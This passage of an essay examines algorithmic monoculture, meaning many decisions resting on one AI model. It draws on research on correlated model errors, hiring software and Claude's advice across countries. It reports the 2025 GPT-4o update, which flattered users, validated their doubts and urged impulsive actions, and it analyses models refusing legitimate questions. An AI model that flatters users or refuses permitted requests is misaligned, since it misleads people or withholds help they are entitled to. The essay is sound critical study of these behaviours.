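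Bovens and Zouridis describe how this worked for Dutch student grants. Officials had to establish whether each applicant was gifted enough and poor enough. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept inadequate accounts, and sometimes rang students to ask how they were doing. Most knew the students they dealt with. But an official might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and one head of department refused to believe that a student who arrived by car needed help.

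The department began to use computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. But automating one step meant standardising others, and a growing number of applicants added to the pressure to standardise. Bovens and Zouridis argue that system analysts and software designers eventually became the main decision-makers in such agencies. Discretion had moved from the people who met the applicants to the people who chose the software's questions and decided how it would process the answers.

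Like the old official, a language model can consider a shopkeeper's muddled accounts, which a fixed form cannot. But how it does so comes from its developer's training, just as the grant software's rules came from its designers. Officials could differ in their views of girls who sew. If a model had absorbed a prejudice against them, every girl whose application mentioned sewing would risk a smaller grant, and if training had removed it, none would. The loss of local discretion in the Dutch system was therefore not always regrettable. A model also has more time for each case than such workers did, whose huge caseloads, according to the summary by Lipsky's publisher, the Russell Sage Foundation, made it impossible to treat people as individuals in the way their jobs required.

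The two arrangements also differ in what an appeal can change. Bovens and Zouridis list the checks that developed around street-level officials, including a superior's signature, a formal objection and an appeal to an administrative court. These checks suit decisions that officials make one at a time. A parent who persuades an assistant that its advice was wrong may get a better reply, but the model that advises the next family still has the same weights.

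### Doctors and judges

Doctors and judges also learn from shared textbooks, pass common exams and follow national guidelines. One could object that shared training doesn't make the copies of a model a single decision-maker any more than it makes a country's doctors one.

The formula partly supports this objection. A million doctors whose errors had a correlation of only 0.1 would count as about ten independent judges. Central training may therefore remove much of a profession's statistical independence, and where a guideline leaves no choice, two doctors may be about as interchangeable as two copies. Professions differ from a model more clearly in what happens after training.

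A doctor who has worked in a fishing village for twenty years has seen patients and mistakes that a city surgeon has not, and that experience changes how she judges the next case. Copies of a model, by contrast, all start each conversation with the same weights. What a copy works out in one conversation stays there, or in saved notes that become part of the input later. The developer can train the model on past conversations, but the copies then change together.

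Professionals also answer personally for what they decide. Anthropic's constitution compares Claude to an experienced senior professional whom others trust to use judgment instead of a checklist. In *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues reply that we trust such people partly because patients or clients can sue them, employers can dismiss them and professional bodies can strike them off. Claude has no professional licence that could be taken away. A developer can lose customers or face a lawsuit over a bad decision, so the critics go too far when they add that nobody faces consequences. But this makes the developer responsible, and the five-step argument also attributes the decision to the developer. Punishing one copy would achieve nothing beyond what retraining the model could.

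Dissent also works differently among copies of a model than among people. A doctor who thinks a guideline is harmful can depart from it and publish what happened, and a judge can write a dissenting opinion that a later court adopts. A copy may object to an instruction, sometimes with good reason, but other copies would tend to object in the same circumstances, so there is no minority that has noticed something the others missed and could persuade them.

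Because members of a profession change their minds at different times, old and new practice exist side by side for years. This can be frustrating when the new practice is better, but it lets people compare the two before everyone has switched. A developer can test a new model on a few users first, but once it releases the model to everyone, the old practice can disappear in a day or two.

### The GPT-4o update

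According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its ChatGPT assistant, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that free users got it back before paying ones.

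According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, though not all of them will have used the new version in those few days. But a few decisions inside one company changed conversations in every country where people used the product, and another decision reversed the change.

Flattery was a value that nobody had chosen, yet it reached every user from a single source. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

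The update also shows why varied replies are poor evidence of separate judgment. A flattering assistant might tell the daughter that she is right to leave and her grandparents that they are right to forbid it. The copies would then disagree, even though the same tendency to please produced both replies.

Central control let OpenAI undo its mistake in less than a week. If a country's counsellors had drifted into flattering their clients, changing their habits could have taken years. Users had some influence through their complaints, but they could not keep the old version while others tried the new one, or decide when to change back. OpenAI concluded that "a single default can't capture every preference" and promised users more control over the assistant's behaviour, including a choice of several default personalities.

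### Whether competition restores independence

A family that distrusts one company's assistant can ask another's. If rival developers' models made unrelated mistakes, having several on the market would restore much of the independence that is lost when everyone uses copies of one model.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models give the same wrong answer, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Good models often agree because they are both right, so the study looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On the HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%,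 compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more on these questions, but so did more accurate models from different companies. As models improve, competing developers may therefore provide less independent judgments.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since a trick question can fool two people who have never met. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same leaderboards with a statistical model that allows for some questions being harder than others. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. But their method estimates difficulty from the answers of the models under study, so if all of those models share a blind spot, it attributes their shared mistake to a hard question. When the researchers included only OpenAI's models, those models seemed almost uncorrelated,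 and the correlation emerged as they added models from other companies. They conclude that the leaderboard data cannot show which explanation is right.

Kohli instead measured difficulty by how much people disagreed. Nine models from seven companies classified how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. Each pair had already been labelled by 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 pairs, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual error rates should have reached about 94%. Differences in difficulty explained only 7% of this shortfall, or 14% with finer difficulty categories. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 barely changed the effective number of independent judges.

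Kohli estimated that panels of people amounted to between 4.0 and 5.8 effective judges across three sets of items. That figure may be too high, because the estimate drew ten labels per item at random from the pooled human answers, which cannot reveal biases that particular people carry from one item to the next. Even so, the results for the models suggest that choosing models from different companies does not guarantee different views. Pairs of models from the same company were only slightly more correlated than pairs from different companies, and the three most similar pairs were all from different companies.

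The parents' question is closer to a moral dilemma than to a test of sentence meaning. In Madur's experiment, the five developers' models all agreed on 79 of the 100 scenarios when they answered without extended reasoning. On the other 21, they usually split three to two or four to one. Half of the scenarios were variants of one another, so the 79 is less precise than it looks. Moral philosophers also dispute most of the split cases, which suggests that a second company's model is most likely to offer a different view where reasonable people differ. Extended reasoning seemed to narrow these disagreements, but 21 scenarios are too few to be sure.

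Other studies of moral verdicts also find a good deal of agreement between models, with exceptions. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), pairs of leading models gave the same ethical label 91% of the time on average. Their labels also closely matched those of the majority of human annotators, so much of the agreement may come from easy cases. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that one model, Qwen 2.5, agreed only weakly with all the others. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), models rated transcripts of classroom teaching, and their ratings correlated much more with one another than with those of expert human observers. Easy cases cannot explain this result, and the models' ratings seem to reflect a shared standard of good teaching that the experts do not use.

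In open-ended writing, Jiang and colleagues found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models' answers to the same request. DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models used some of the same phrases when asked to advertise a phone case. The averages are less striking under the corrected comparison, where answers with different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72. The evidence from metaphors is more persuasive. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. They stress that time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and that the remaining answers contained many other images. They also found that prompting could reliably make the answers more varied.

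Gorecki and Hardt, in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, compared 50 models on six prediction tasks, each with four variations of the prompt. They place the evidence between the two extremes in their title. The models were similar, but they rarely all shut out the same person. Changing the prompt also produced some variety within a single model, so operators who write different instructions can make its decisions less uniform.

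Competition seems to restore some independence, though much less than the number of companies suggests. At Kohli's average correlation of 0.39, asking a second company's model raises the effective number of judges from 1 to about 1.4. A second copy of the first model would usually add far less. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, likewise argue that several algorithms carry more information than one, provided each is as good. But a family gets this benefit only if it asks more than one model about a dispute, which most families are unlikely to do.

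### Small leanings across many conversations

A slight leaning in a single reply may hardly matter to the family that receives it, but MacAskill and Davidson (2026) argue in *The importance of AI character* that such modest effects could have an enormous total impact across hundreds of millions of interactions. They compare AI companies to an employer choosing humanity's entire future workforce from a wider range of personalities than humans have.

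Suppose 100 million people ask for advice on a choice between two options, and each adviser's leaning shifts the chance of one option by one percentage point. If the advisers are copies with the same leaning, about a million choices move in the same direction. If they are separate counsellors with equally strong but independent leanings, the effects almost cancel, and the typical net shift is about 100 choices.

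Real counsellors share a culture and often similar training, so their leanings are not independent. With a correlation of 0.1 between them, the typical net shift would be over 300,000 choices. Human advice can therefore shift a society's choices considerably, and copying might make the shift about three times as large in this example, rather than the ten thousand times it would be if counsellors' leanings were independent. The larger difference is that a developer can change the leanings of every copy within a day, which no one could do with 100 million counsellors.

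MacAskill and Davidson take seriously the objection that companies have little freedom to choose a model's character. Competition may push them all towards whatever users and governments will pay for, or models that each user can customise. People also give models instructions and can ignore advice they dislike. On this view, differences in character would have only a marginal effect on what happens.

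They reply that these pressures are real but leave companies room for choice. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok differ noticeably, and all survive in the market. Companies can also make changes that users barely notice, and people's expectations of AI will depend partly on the models they use early on. Instructions also often leave a lot open, because people don't always know what they want. MacAskill and Davidson give the example of someone who asks an AI whom to vote for, with only weak views and no firm idea of how to think the question through. Such a person would be happy with many replies, and a parent caught between a daughter and her grandparents may well be in the same position.

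## What happens when many decisions share one algorithm

Researchers have studied shared algorithms most closely in hiring, where many employers buy screening software from the same few companies. An applicant whom the software marks down at one firm may well face the same software at the next. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or on algorithms built from shared parts. In a polyculture, decision-makers in the same field rely on different algorithms. Both words come from farming, where a single disease can wipe out a harvest if everyone has planted the same crop.

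Hiring has a worked-out theory and millions of recorded decisions. Choosing between job applicants is very different from advising a family on whether a daughter should leave home, but knowing what goes wrong in hiring makes it easier to tell which problems would carry over to advice.

### A better algorithm that leaves both firms worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) examines whether sharing an algorithm can do harm in ordinary conditions. Warnings about monoculture often concern a shock instead, such as a financial crisis in which every lender's credit model fails at once. In the paper's model, two firms each want to hire one person. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluator or an algorithm that one vendor sells to both firms. The two evaluators make mistakes independently. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator,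 but it gives both firms the same ranking, mistakes included. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the candidate it ranks highest among those still available.

Suppose three people apply. Ana is worth 2 to whichever firm hires her, Ben is worth 1 and Cleo is worth 0. In the Mallows model, one of the models of error that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, a ranking becomes less likely by a fixed factor for every pair of candidates in the wrong order. If the factor is 2 for the firms' evaluators and 2.2 for the algorithm, an evaluator puts Ana first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. A firm's average gain then depends on what both firms use:

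| | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its own evaluator | 1.241 | 1.227 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 1.282 | 1.239 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both buy it. They then gain 1.239 each, but would have gained 1.241 each if neither had bought it. They gain less because they miss Ana more often. The algorithm ranks her last 12.4% of the time, and then neither firm hires her. With separate evaluators, a firm that misjudges her leaves her for a competitor that may judge her correctly, so both miss her only 11.6% of the time.

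Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however good two firms' own evaluators are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will rationally adopt and that will lower the combined quality of the people they hire. This is true whenever two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate evaluators disagree about who is best, each one's first choice is still better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires later does better if the earlier firm used a less accurate ranking. They compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone's journey because each driver has a reason to take it.

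The loss in the example is only about 0.2%, but in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples it is about 4%. A much more accurate algorithm would still help both firms, since a perfect ranking always gets Ana and Ben hired. The result also depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. In Plackett-Luce, another standard model, sharing makes no difference. With some kinds of error and 15 candidates, a firm can even do better by copying its competitor's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own. Hedden and Raghavan cite a later proof that when firms can choose freely between shared and independent rankings, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one they reach, and the gap is usually much smaller.

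The theory shows that a shared tool can lower quality, but not that it usually does. Neither firm would detect the drop by checking its own hires, because each would correctly see that it does better with the algorithm than without it.

### Measuring whether the same people lose everywhere

The firms in this model lose a little quality, but one of the three candidates goes without a job in any case. Candidates care more about whether the same person loses out everywhere. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure this. They call the problem outcome homogenization, and it means that the same people get the same result from many decision-makers more often than independent decisions would produce. For rejections, the measure is:

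homogenization ratio = observed rate of rejection by everyone / rate expected if decisions were independent

Suppose three employers each reject 20% of applicants. If they decide independently, all three will reject the same person 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. If 8% of applicants are in fact rejected by all three, the ratio of the actual rate to the expected rate is 8/0.8 = 10. A ratio of 1 would mean that applicants are rejected by all three no more often than chance predicts.

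A large ratio may partly reflect how rare rejection is. If three employers each reject 20% of applicants and always reject the same people, the ratio is 25, but if they each reject half, it cannot exceed 4. The ratio also does not show why the decisions agree. Every law firm may turn away someone who has not passed the bar exam, even if the firms share no software.

To test whether sharing causes the problem, Bommasani and colleagues trained sets of simple models on financial and census records. Each model in a set predicted something different, such as whether a person had a job or health insurance. The models in a set learned either from the same people's records or from records of different people drawn from the same source. Sharing records generally raised the ratio, though with several exceptions, while average error rates stayed almost the same, so checking accuracy alone would have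 missed the difference. Checking racial groups might have missed it too, because the ratio for racial groups stayed near 1 while the ratio for individuals was higher.

The results for shared foundation models were mixed. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others adapt to particular tasks, much as operators build products on a developer's assistant. The researchers used one called CLIP to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Models that shared CLIP failed on the same faces less than models trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They guess that CLIP's much broader training kept the adapted models from learning the quirks of one collection of photographs.

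How the researchers adapted a foundation model also mattered. Outcomes were more alike when they left the model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top than when they let training adjust the whole model. The same was true of a language model adapted to four text tasks. But adjusting less than 0.1% of the language model's weights produced about as little homogenization as adjusting all of them, so how much of a model products share is a poor predictor of how alike their results will be. An operator that only writes instructions leaves every weight unchanged, so its product might resemble others built on the same model, but these experiments can't settle that because sorting texts into categories is too unlike a conversation.

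### Commercial systems that fail the same people

These were laboratory models. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) made the same kind of comparison with commercial products. It used recorded results from nine systems, by companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Baidu. Three systems recognised spoken commands, three judged the emotion on a face, and three judged whether a text was positive or negative. On all eleven datasets, all three systems failed on the same input more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

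On one set of voice recordings, for example, the systems' error rates were 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings. In fact, all three failed on 12.9%, nearly five times as many. Someone whose voice is in that 12.9% gains nothing by switching from one company's product to another's.

Toups and colleagues found little sign over three years that competition fixes this, even though a company could win customers by serving the people its rivals fail. When a system improved, only about 10% of the improvement came on cases that both of its competitors got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected. For example, Amazon's text system became more accurate on one dataset between 2020 and 2021. It began to get 78 texts right that all three systems had failed on, but it also began to fail on 78 others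 that both competitors already got wrong.

Hard cases account for part of this, and may also explain some of the agreement between language models. The systems failed together more often on faces whose expression human labellers disagreed about, but they also failed together on some faces that nearly all the labellers read the same way. Difficulty would explain the whole pattern only if about a quarter of the cases were some three and a half times harder than average. Toups and colleagues could not test the other explanation, that the companies had used the same data or components, because the companies disclose so little about how they build their products.

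Their results for skin disease show that people can be less varied than machines. Two models and two board-certified dermatologists judged whether the growths in 656 images were malignant. The dermatologists were more alike than the models in which images they got right and wrong. But on the darkest skin, both models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than expected by chance, while on the lightest skin they did so 1.5 points less often. The dermatologists' agreement did not vary significantly with skin tone. Replacing these two doctors with these two models would have made outcomes less uniform overall, but would have concentrated the shared failures on darker-skinned patients.

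### Four million job applications

The largest body of evidence on algorithmic monoculture in practice comes from one vendor, pymetrics, which screens job applicants for large employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records of 3.4 million applicants and 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, between December 2018 and December 2022.

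Applicants play 12 or 16 online games that pymetrics designed to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each position, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role from random other players. The model then recommends the applicants whose play most resembles that of the staff. On average, it did not recommend 42% of applicants. The researchers treat this as a rejection because employers received about 2,400 applications per position and were unlikely to look further at anyone the model had not recommended.

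They looked first at race. US regulators may investigate a hiring process if it selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group and the difference is statistically significant. Overall, pymetrics's recommendations pass this test, with selection rates of 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for White applicants. But overall rates can hide disparities within individual jobs. A vendor that recommended only men to be doctors and only women to be nurses might have equal rates overall.

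When Bommasani and colleagues applied the test to each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed it for Black applicants, and these positions received 26% of all applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions failed, and these received 15% of all applications from Asian people. If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most successful group for each position, it would have recommended about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people. These gaps appeared even though pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before using it.

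These disparities are serious, but they don't show that sharing a vendor caused them. Separate employers discriminate too. The researchers cite an earlier experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, which found discrimination against applicants with distinctively Black names at 7% of positions. The two figures come from different methods, so we can learn little from the gap between them. The racial results are also incomplete. Only about 40% of applicants reported their race, and the researchers expect they missed some positions that would fail the test.

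The results for individuals bear more directly on monoculture. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected 42% of applicants, the average rate, about 3% would have received none. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% received none. For every number of applications, total rejection was more common than in the researchers' own comparison, which accounts for how selective each position was.

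The 4% figure for ten applications represents only about 21 people, because just 522 applicants applied to exactly ten positions. About 84% of applicants applied to a single pymetrics position, so they could not be rejected repeatedly within these data. People who keep getting rejected may also keep applying, which would make total rejection more common among frequent applicants than it would be if everyone applied ten times.

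Most of these people were not assessed by the same model twice, because different companies shared only 42 models and few applicants encountered one of those more than once. But pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days. Different models were therefore evaluating the same results, which might have come from one bad day. This is monoculture in the broader sense of shared parts, and it resembles operators writing different instructions for the same underlying model.

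The researchers compared their result with data from Kline and colleagues, who had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that data, the rate of total rejection was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues take this to suggest that the excess they found may be specific to centralised screening. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kline and colleagues designed their invented applicants to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ways that any employer might notice. If some people are weak candidates everywhere, they will be rejected everywhere, even when firms decide independently.

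The study cannot rule this out, because it has no independent measure of how good the applicants were. But when the researchers had pymetrics run a sample of 939 applicants through 495 models, even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 of them. In a more realistic simulation, in which people applied only to positions connected to those they had actually chosen, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below one in a thousand, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

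We also don't know what employers did with the recommendations, or whether vendors that screen applicants by CV instead of by games would show the same pattern. The safest conclusion is that applicants screened repeatedly by the same vendor get fewer separate chances than they probably think.

### Whether exclusion by a shared algorithm is a wrong

Suppose a hiring manager will interview only people who wear purple shoelaces. Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that this does not wrong the people she turns away. They call a decision arbitrary if it serves the decision-maker's own aims badly. An employer who picks staff inefficiently harms herself, and applicants have no general right that she pursue her own interests well. She does wrong them if she breaks a promise or rejects them for their race, but then the wrong is the broken promise or the discrimination rather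 than the arbitrariness.

Algorithms can also reject people for reasons as arbitrary as purple shoelaces. If the few graduates of one college in the training data happened to be bad employees, the software may give a lower score to everyone who went there. A single employer using this software is no worse than a manager who rejects people arbitrarily. But once many employers use it, or use different software trained on the same data, the same people lose access to a whole area of life for a reason that helps nobody. Creel and Hellman hold that exclusion on this scale needs a justification, and that an arbitrary rule has none. Even an accurate rule may not be justified, since its accuracy shows only that it is good for the employer. The seriousness of the wrong depends on how many opportunities people lose and how much those opportunities matter.

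This argument holds even without bias against a recognised group. Software could pass every usual test of fairness between races and sexes and still keep misjudging the same few individuals.

Hedden and Raghavan think the argument overlooks that a person hired by one firm stops competing for jobs at others. If both firms rank applicants the same way, the runner-up at the first is the top remaining candidate at the second. As long as the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people left without one, whatever software the firms use.

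Their example again has three candidates and two firms. If we know nothing about the algorithms, we can treat all rankings as equally likely. Under monoculture there are six possible rankings, and Cleo ends up jobless in the two that put her last. Under polyculture there are 36 possible pairs of rankings, and she ends up jobless in 12 of them, so her risk is one in three either way. Polyculture may change who is left out, but the number of people left out stays the same.

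They make a similar reply about groups. Ninety algorithms are less likely to all be biased against some group than one is, but under polyculture a group can lose out without being at the bottom of any ranking. Someone whom every firm ranks second may get nothing if each firm has a different favourite. Whether monoculture puts a group at greater risk therefore depends on the algorithms. Monoculture is worse if every available algorithm is severely biased against one group or another. If none is, polyculture can still exclude a whole group by chance, which monoculture cannot do. A single ranking is also easier to inspect for discrimination than the combined effect of many.

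This seems to answer the claim that monoculture puts more people out of work, but it is a weaker answer to someone who is left out for a bad reason. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the same people need not lose every year, because any decent algorithm responds to new qualifications and recent performance. But real products may respond slowly, since the pymetrics records show that one session of games could affect an applicant's results for most of a year. However, the hiring study counts recommendations rather than jobs, so it shows that some people fail every screening, but not that more people end up unemployed.

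Hedden and Raghavan find another objection to monoculture more persuasive: it wastes information. They simulated the hiring of 1,000 candidates whom firms could judge only imperfectly. Firms with separate estimates hired better people than firms that shared one equally accurate estimate, because the separate estimates together contained more information. Firms that shared the average of all the separate estimates did best. A single algorithm could therefore avoid the loss by combining many others, but someone would have to build those first, and Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this is always practical.

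### From jobs to refusals and moral advice

None of these writers applies the argument to a model that uses moral discretion. Doing so is an extrapolation, and it changes parts of the argument considerably.

When an assistant refuses to tell the daughter how to rent a room without her grandparents' consent, nobody else gets an answer as a result, because the number of answers isn't fixed. Hedden and Raghavan grant that their result changes in a case of this kind. If every firm hired anyone who scored above a fixed threshold, a candidate would have a better chance under polyculture. They set that case aside for hiring because it implicitly involves more jobs under polyculture. The same reply doesn't work for refusals, since answering one more person doesn't reduce the answers available to others.

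Creel and Hellman's worry about exclusion therefore applies more strongly to refusals than to the hiring decisions they wrote about. Suppose three companies' models each refuse 20% of legitimate questions about leaving home. If they refuse independently, all three will refuse a daughter's question only 0.8% of the time. If they share the same way of deciding, all three will refuse it 20% of the time. Real models fall between these cases, since rival companies' models often agree but not always. The difference matters only to people who try more than one model, though.

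The same arithmetic favours monoculture when the request is dangerous. Suppose each of three models refuses 80% of requests for help with making a poison. If they refuse independently, somebody who tries all three gets help 49% of the time. If they always refuse the same requests, that falls to 20%. Varied judgment protects people with legitimate questions from one model's mistaken caution, but it also gives a poisoner more chances to find a mistakenly permissive model, so it would be odd to want developers' judgments to be independent on every subject.

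Hedden and Raghavan suggest that competition might limit exclusion when the number of places isn't fixed. They point out that if every film award went to the same actor, nobody would watch the later ceremonies, so the organisers would have a reason to choose differently. A developer might likewise attract customers by answering requests that its rivals refuse. But Toups and colleagues found that companies in the commercial systems they studied mostly improved on cases their rivals already handled well, which gives some reason to doubt this. Companies may also be refusing for a shared reason, such as fear of the same lawsuit, in which case none of them has much incentive to answer.

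The theory fits refusals better than advice. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, Ana really is better than Ben, so the firms are worse off when they miss her. But the parents' question may have no right answer, and if it has none, a shared model can't make a society's advice less accurate.

The homogenization ratio is more flexible. Bommasani and colleagues allow that hiring may have no correct answers either, and suggest that one can count rejections instead of mistakes. That works for refusals, which are at least unwelcome to the person who asked, but not for advice. If every model sides with the grandparents, the result is bad from the daughter's point of view and perhaps good from theirs. We would have to decide who is right in the quarrel before we could say whom the models had failed.

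Many questions about values have factual parts, and the theory does apply to those. A model can be wrong about whether the daughter can pay rent on a student's income, or whether people who drop out of a course usually return to it. If every family relies on the same mistaken estimate, a second source would help them just as a second evaluator helps the firms. Combining many models' estimates would help too. But combining their moral leanings gives a compromise, which isn't guaranteed to be closer to the truth or to suit any particular family. Defenders of subsidiarity make the same complaint about central bodies that settle on an average.

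Creel and Hellman's argument carries over better than the others because it doesn't depend on errors. They object to people losing many opportunities at once without a good enough reason. They add that the concern is less grave where less is at stake, and a person loses very little from one cautious reply about a family dispute. The concern would be more serious if every school used the same model to decide which students may defer a year.

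### When many people follow the same advice

Screening software affects applicants whether or not they agree with it, but advice affects people only if they take it. The hiring evidence therefore cannot show whether people who consult the same model come to write or think alike. Hedden and Raghavan describe a way shared advice could do harm even if each piece of it were sensible, and they call this perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture.

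Suppose people choose one after another between two options, neither of which always works. Each person picks the option with the better record so far. If the better option happens to do badly early on, people stop choosing it, and its record never recovers. If the same people are instead split into groups that cannot see one another's results, one group may abandon the better option while another sticks with it. Somebody who later looked at all the records would then be more likely to see which was better. In simulations with 1,000 choices, Hedden and Raghavan found that more separate groups meant fewer failures to identify the better option. They also prove that with enough choices, a single group always fails more often than several separate ones.

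Hiring offers some protection against this, because the firms cannot all hire the same favourite and have to try other people. But any number of families can follow the same advice at once. If an assistant tends to recommend that daughters finish their course before moving out, few of the families who follow that advice would find out how a compromise, such as moving out but studying part-time, might have gone. In Hedden and Raghavan's model, people learn how earlier choices turned out. An assistant may never receive any report of how the daughter's first year away went, so the common recommendation could persist without any record of its results.

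They also give reasons why the harm may be limited. Large online platforms deliberately show some people options that look second-best, to learn more about those options. And if people differ enough in what they want, or if some ignore the recommendation, their choices supply that information anyway. Families differ a great deal, and many will ignore a chatbot. The danger is greatest where people have little to go on besides the advice, because they have the least reason to depart from it.

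Competition can also lead people to make different choices. Hedden and Raghavan note that someone who uses AI to produce content wants it to be good but also different from what competitors produce. Two advertisers who get the same slogan from a model therefore both have a reason to change it, but families who get the same advice about their daughters have no such reason and will probably never learn that the advice was the same.

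## How far a model's answers change with local conditions

Whether families in different countries get the same advice depends on how much a model's answers change with what it learns about them. Step 3 of the argument is that any difference between the model's verdicts comes from one decision function. That follows from how companies run copies of a model, so measuring the answers could not refute it. But measurements can show whether the function gives nearly the same verdict for Sweden and Bangladesh or gives each a verdict that suits local life. The comparison with a distant central authority is much more damaging if the verdicts hardly differ.

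### Tone, substance and responsiveness

Suppose the assistant advises the parent in Bangladesh to let the daughter go, speaking respectfully of the grandparents, and gives the parent in Sweden the same advice more bluntly. Only the tone differs. If it instead advises the Bangladeshi parent to make the daughter wait a year, the substance differs too, but the difference may have nothing to do with Bangladesh. Random sampling might have produced it, or the parent might have written in Bengali and the model's Bengali training text might contain more advice to be patient.

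An answer is responsive if its substance changes with relevant differences between places or communities. The advice to wait would be responsive if it depended on, for example, how hard it is for a young woman to rent a room alone in that city. To show this, researchers have to vary the local conditions, keep the rest of the request the same, and find that the recommendation changes by more than chance. They also need independent evidence of what the people concerned value or need, because otherwise a model that guesses from stereotypes can look as adaptable as one that understands the place.

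### Claude's advice to users in twelve countries

Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, came close to testing the parents' case. The study used 55 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about topics such as religion, gender and politics. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, first answered each survey question five times. Pourdavood then rewrote each question as a request for advice. For example, a question about homosexuality became a message from a parent whose 19-year-old son has just come out as gay, and the son's grandparents want him told that this is wrong. Claude answered each request once with no country named and once for each of twelve countries, including Sweden and Bangladesh, with an opening sentence such as "I'm writing to you from Bangladesh".

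In the survey, Claude's answers correlated most strongly with the national averages of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands and New Zealand, and most weakly with Libya's (0.28). The United States ranked 14th. On 31 of the 47 questions with enough usable answers, Claude's position was outside the range of the 90 national averages. For instance, it rated homosexuality 10 out of 10 for justifiability every time, while the highest national average was 9.02.

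This is less extraordinary than it sounds, because plenty of individuals choose 10, even though a country's average can reach 10 only if everybody there does. Pourdavood acknowledges that the ends of the scales may exaggerate how extreme Claude is. That doesn't explain every case, since Claude chose 2, which is not an end of the scale, on a ten-point question about income equality where national averages ran from 4.37 to 9.37. These figures describe the opinions Claude states in a survey, not the advice it gives.

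Pourdavood had Claude Sonnet 4 rate each reply on the scale of the original survey question. Naming a country barely moved the scores. The average shift ranged from −0.17 standard deviations for Bangladesh to +0.09 for France. The average size of the shifts, regardless of direction, was 0.108, and researchers conventionally call even 0.2 a small effect. For eleven of the countries, Pourdavood also checked the direction of each change against local survey results. Naming the country changed the score in 138 of 545 question-country pairs. Of those changes, 60% were toward the country's own values, so the advice moved closer to local opinion in about 15% of all pairs and further from it in about 10%.

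The average shift probably understates how much the answers changed. A high number means a permissive view on some of the survey's scales and a strict view on others, so consistent changes can cancel out. The count of 138 avoids that problem, but chance may account for some of the changes because Claude gave only one reply per request and country, at a setting that allows a lot of randomness.

Claude also sorted its own replies by style. Of these, 61% set out several views but leaned toward one, 30% gave clear direction, and only 3.5% deferred to the user's own culture or values. The mix of styles was much the same for every country and varied mainly by topic. On gender and family, 80% of replies gave clear direction, compared with 13% on moral questions such as abortion and euthanasia. Pourdavood concludes that Claude adjusts its framing to the country but not its values. Because the styles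 differed so little between countries, the evidence that even the framing changes is thin.

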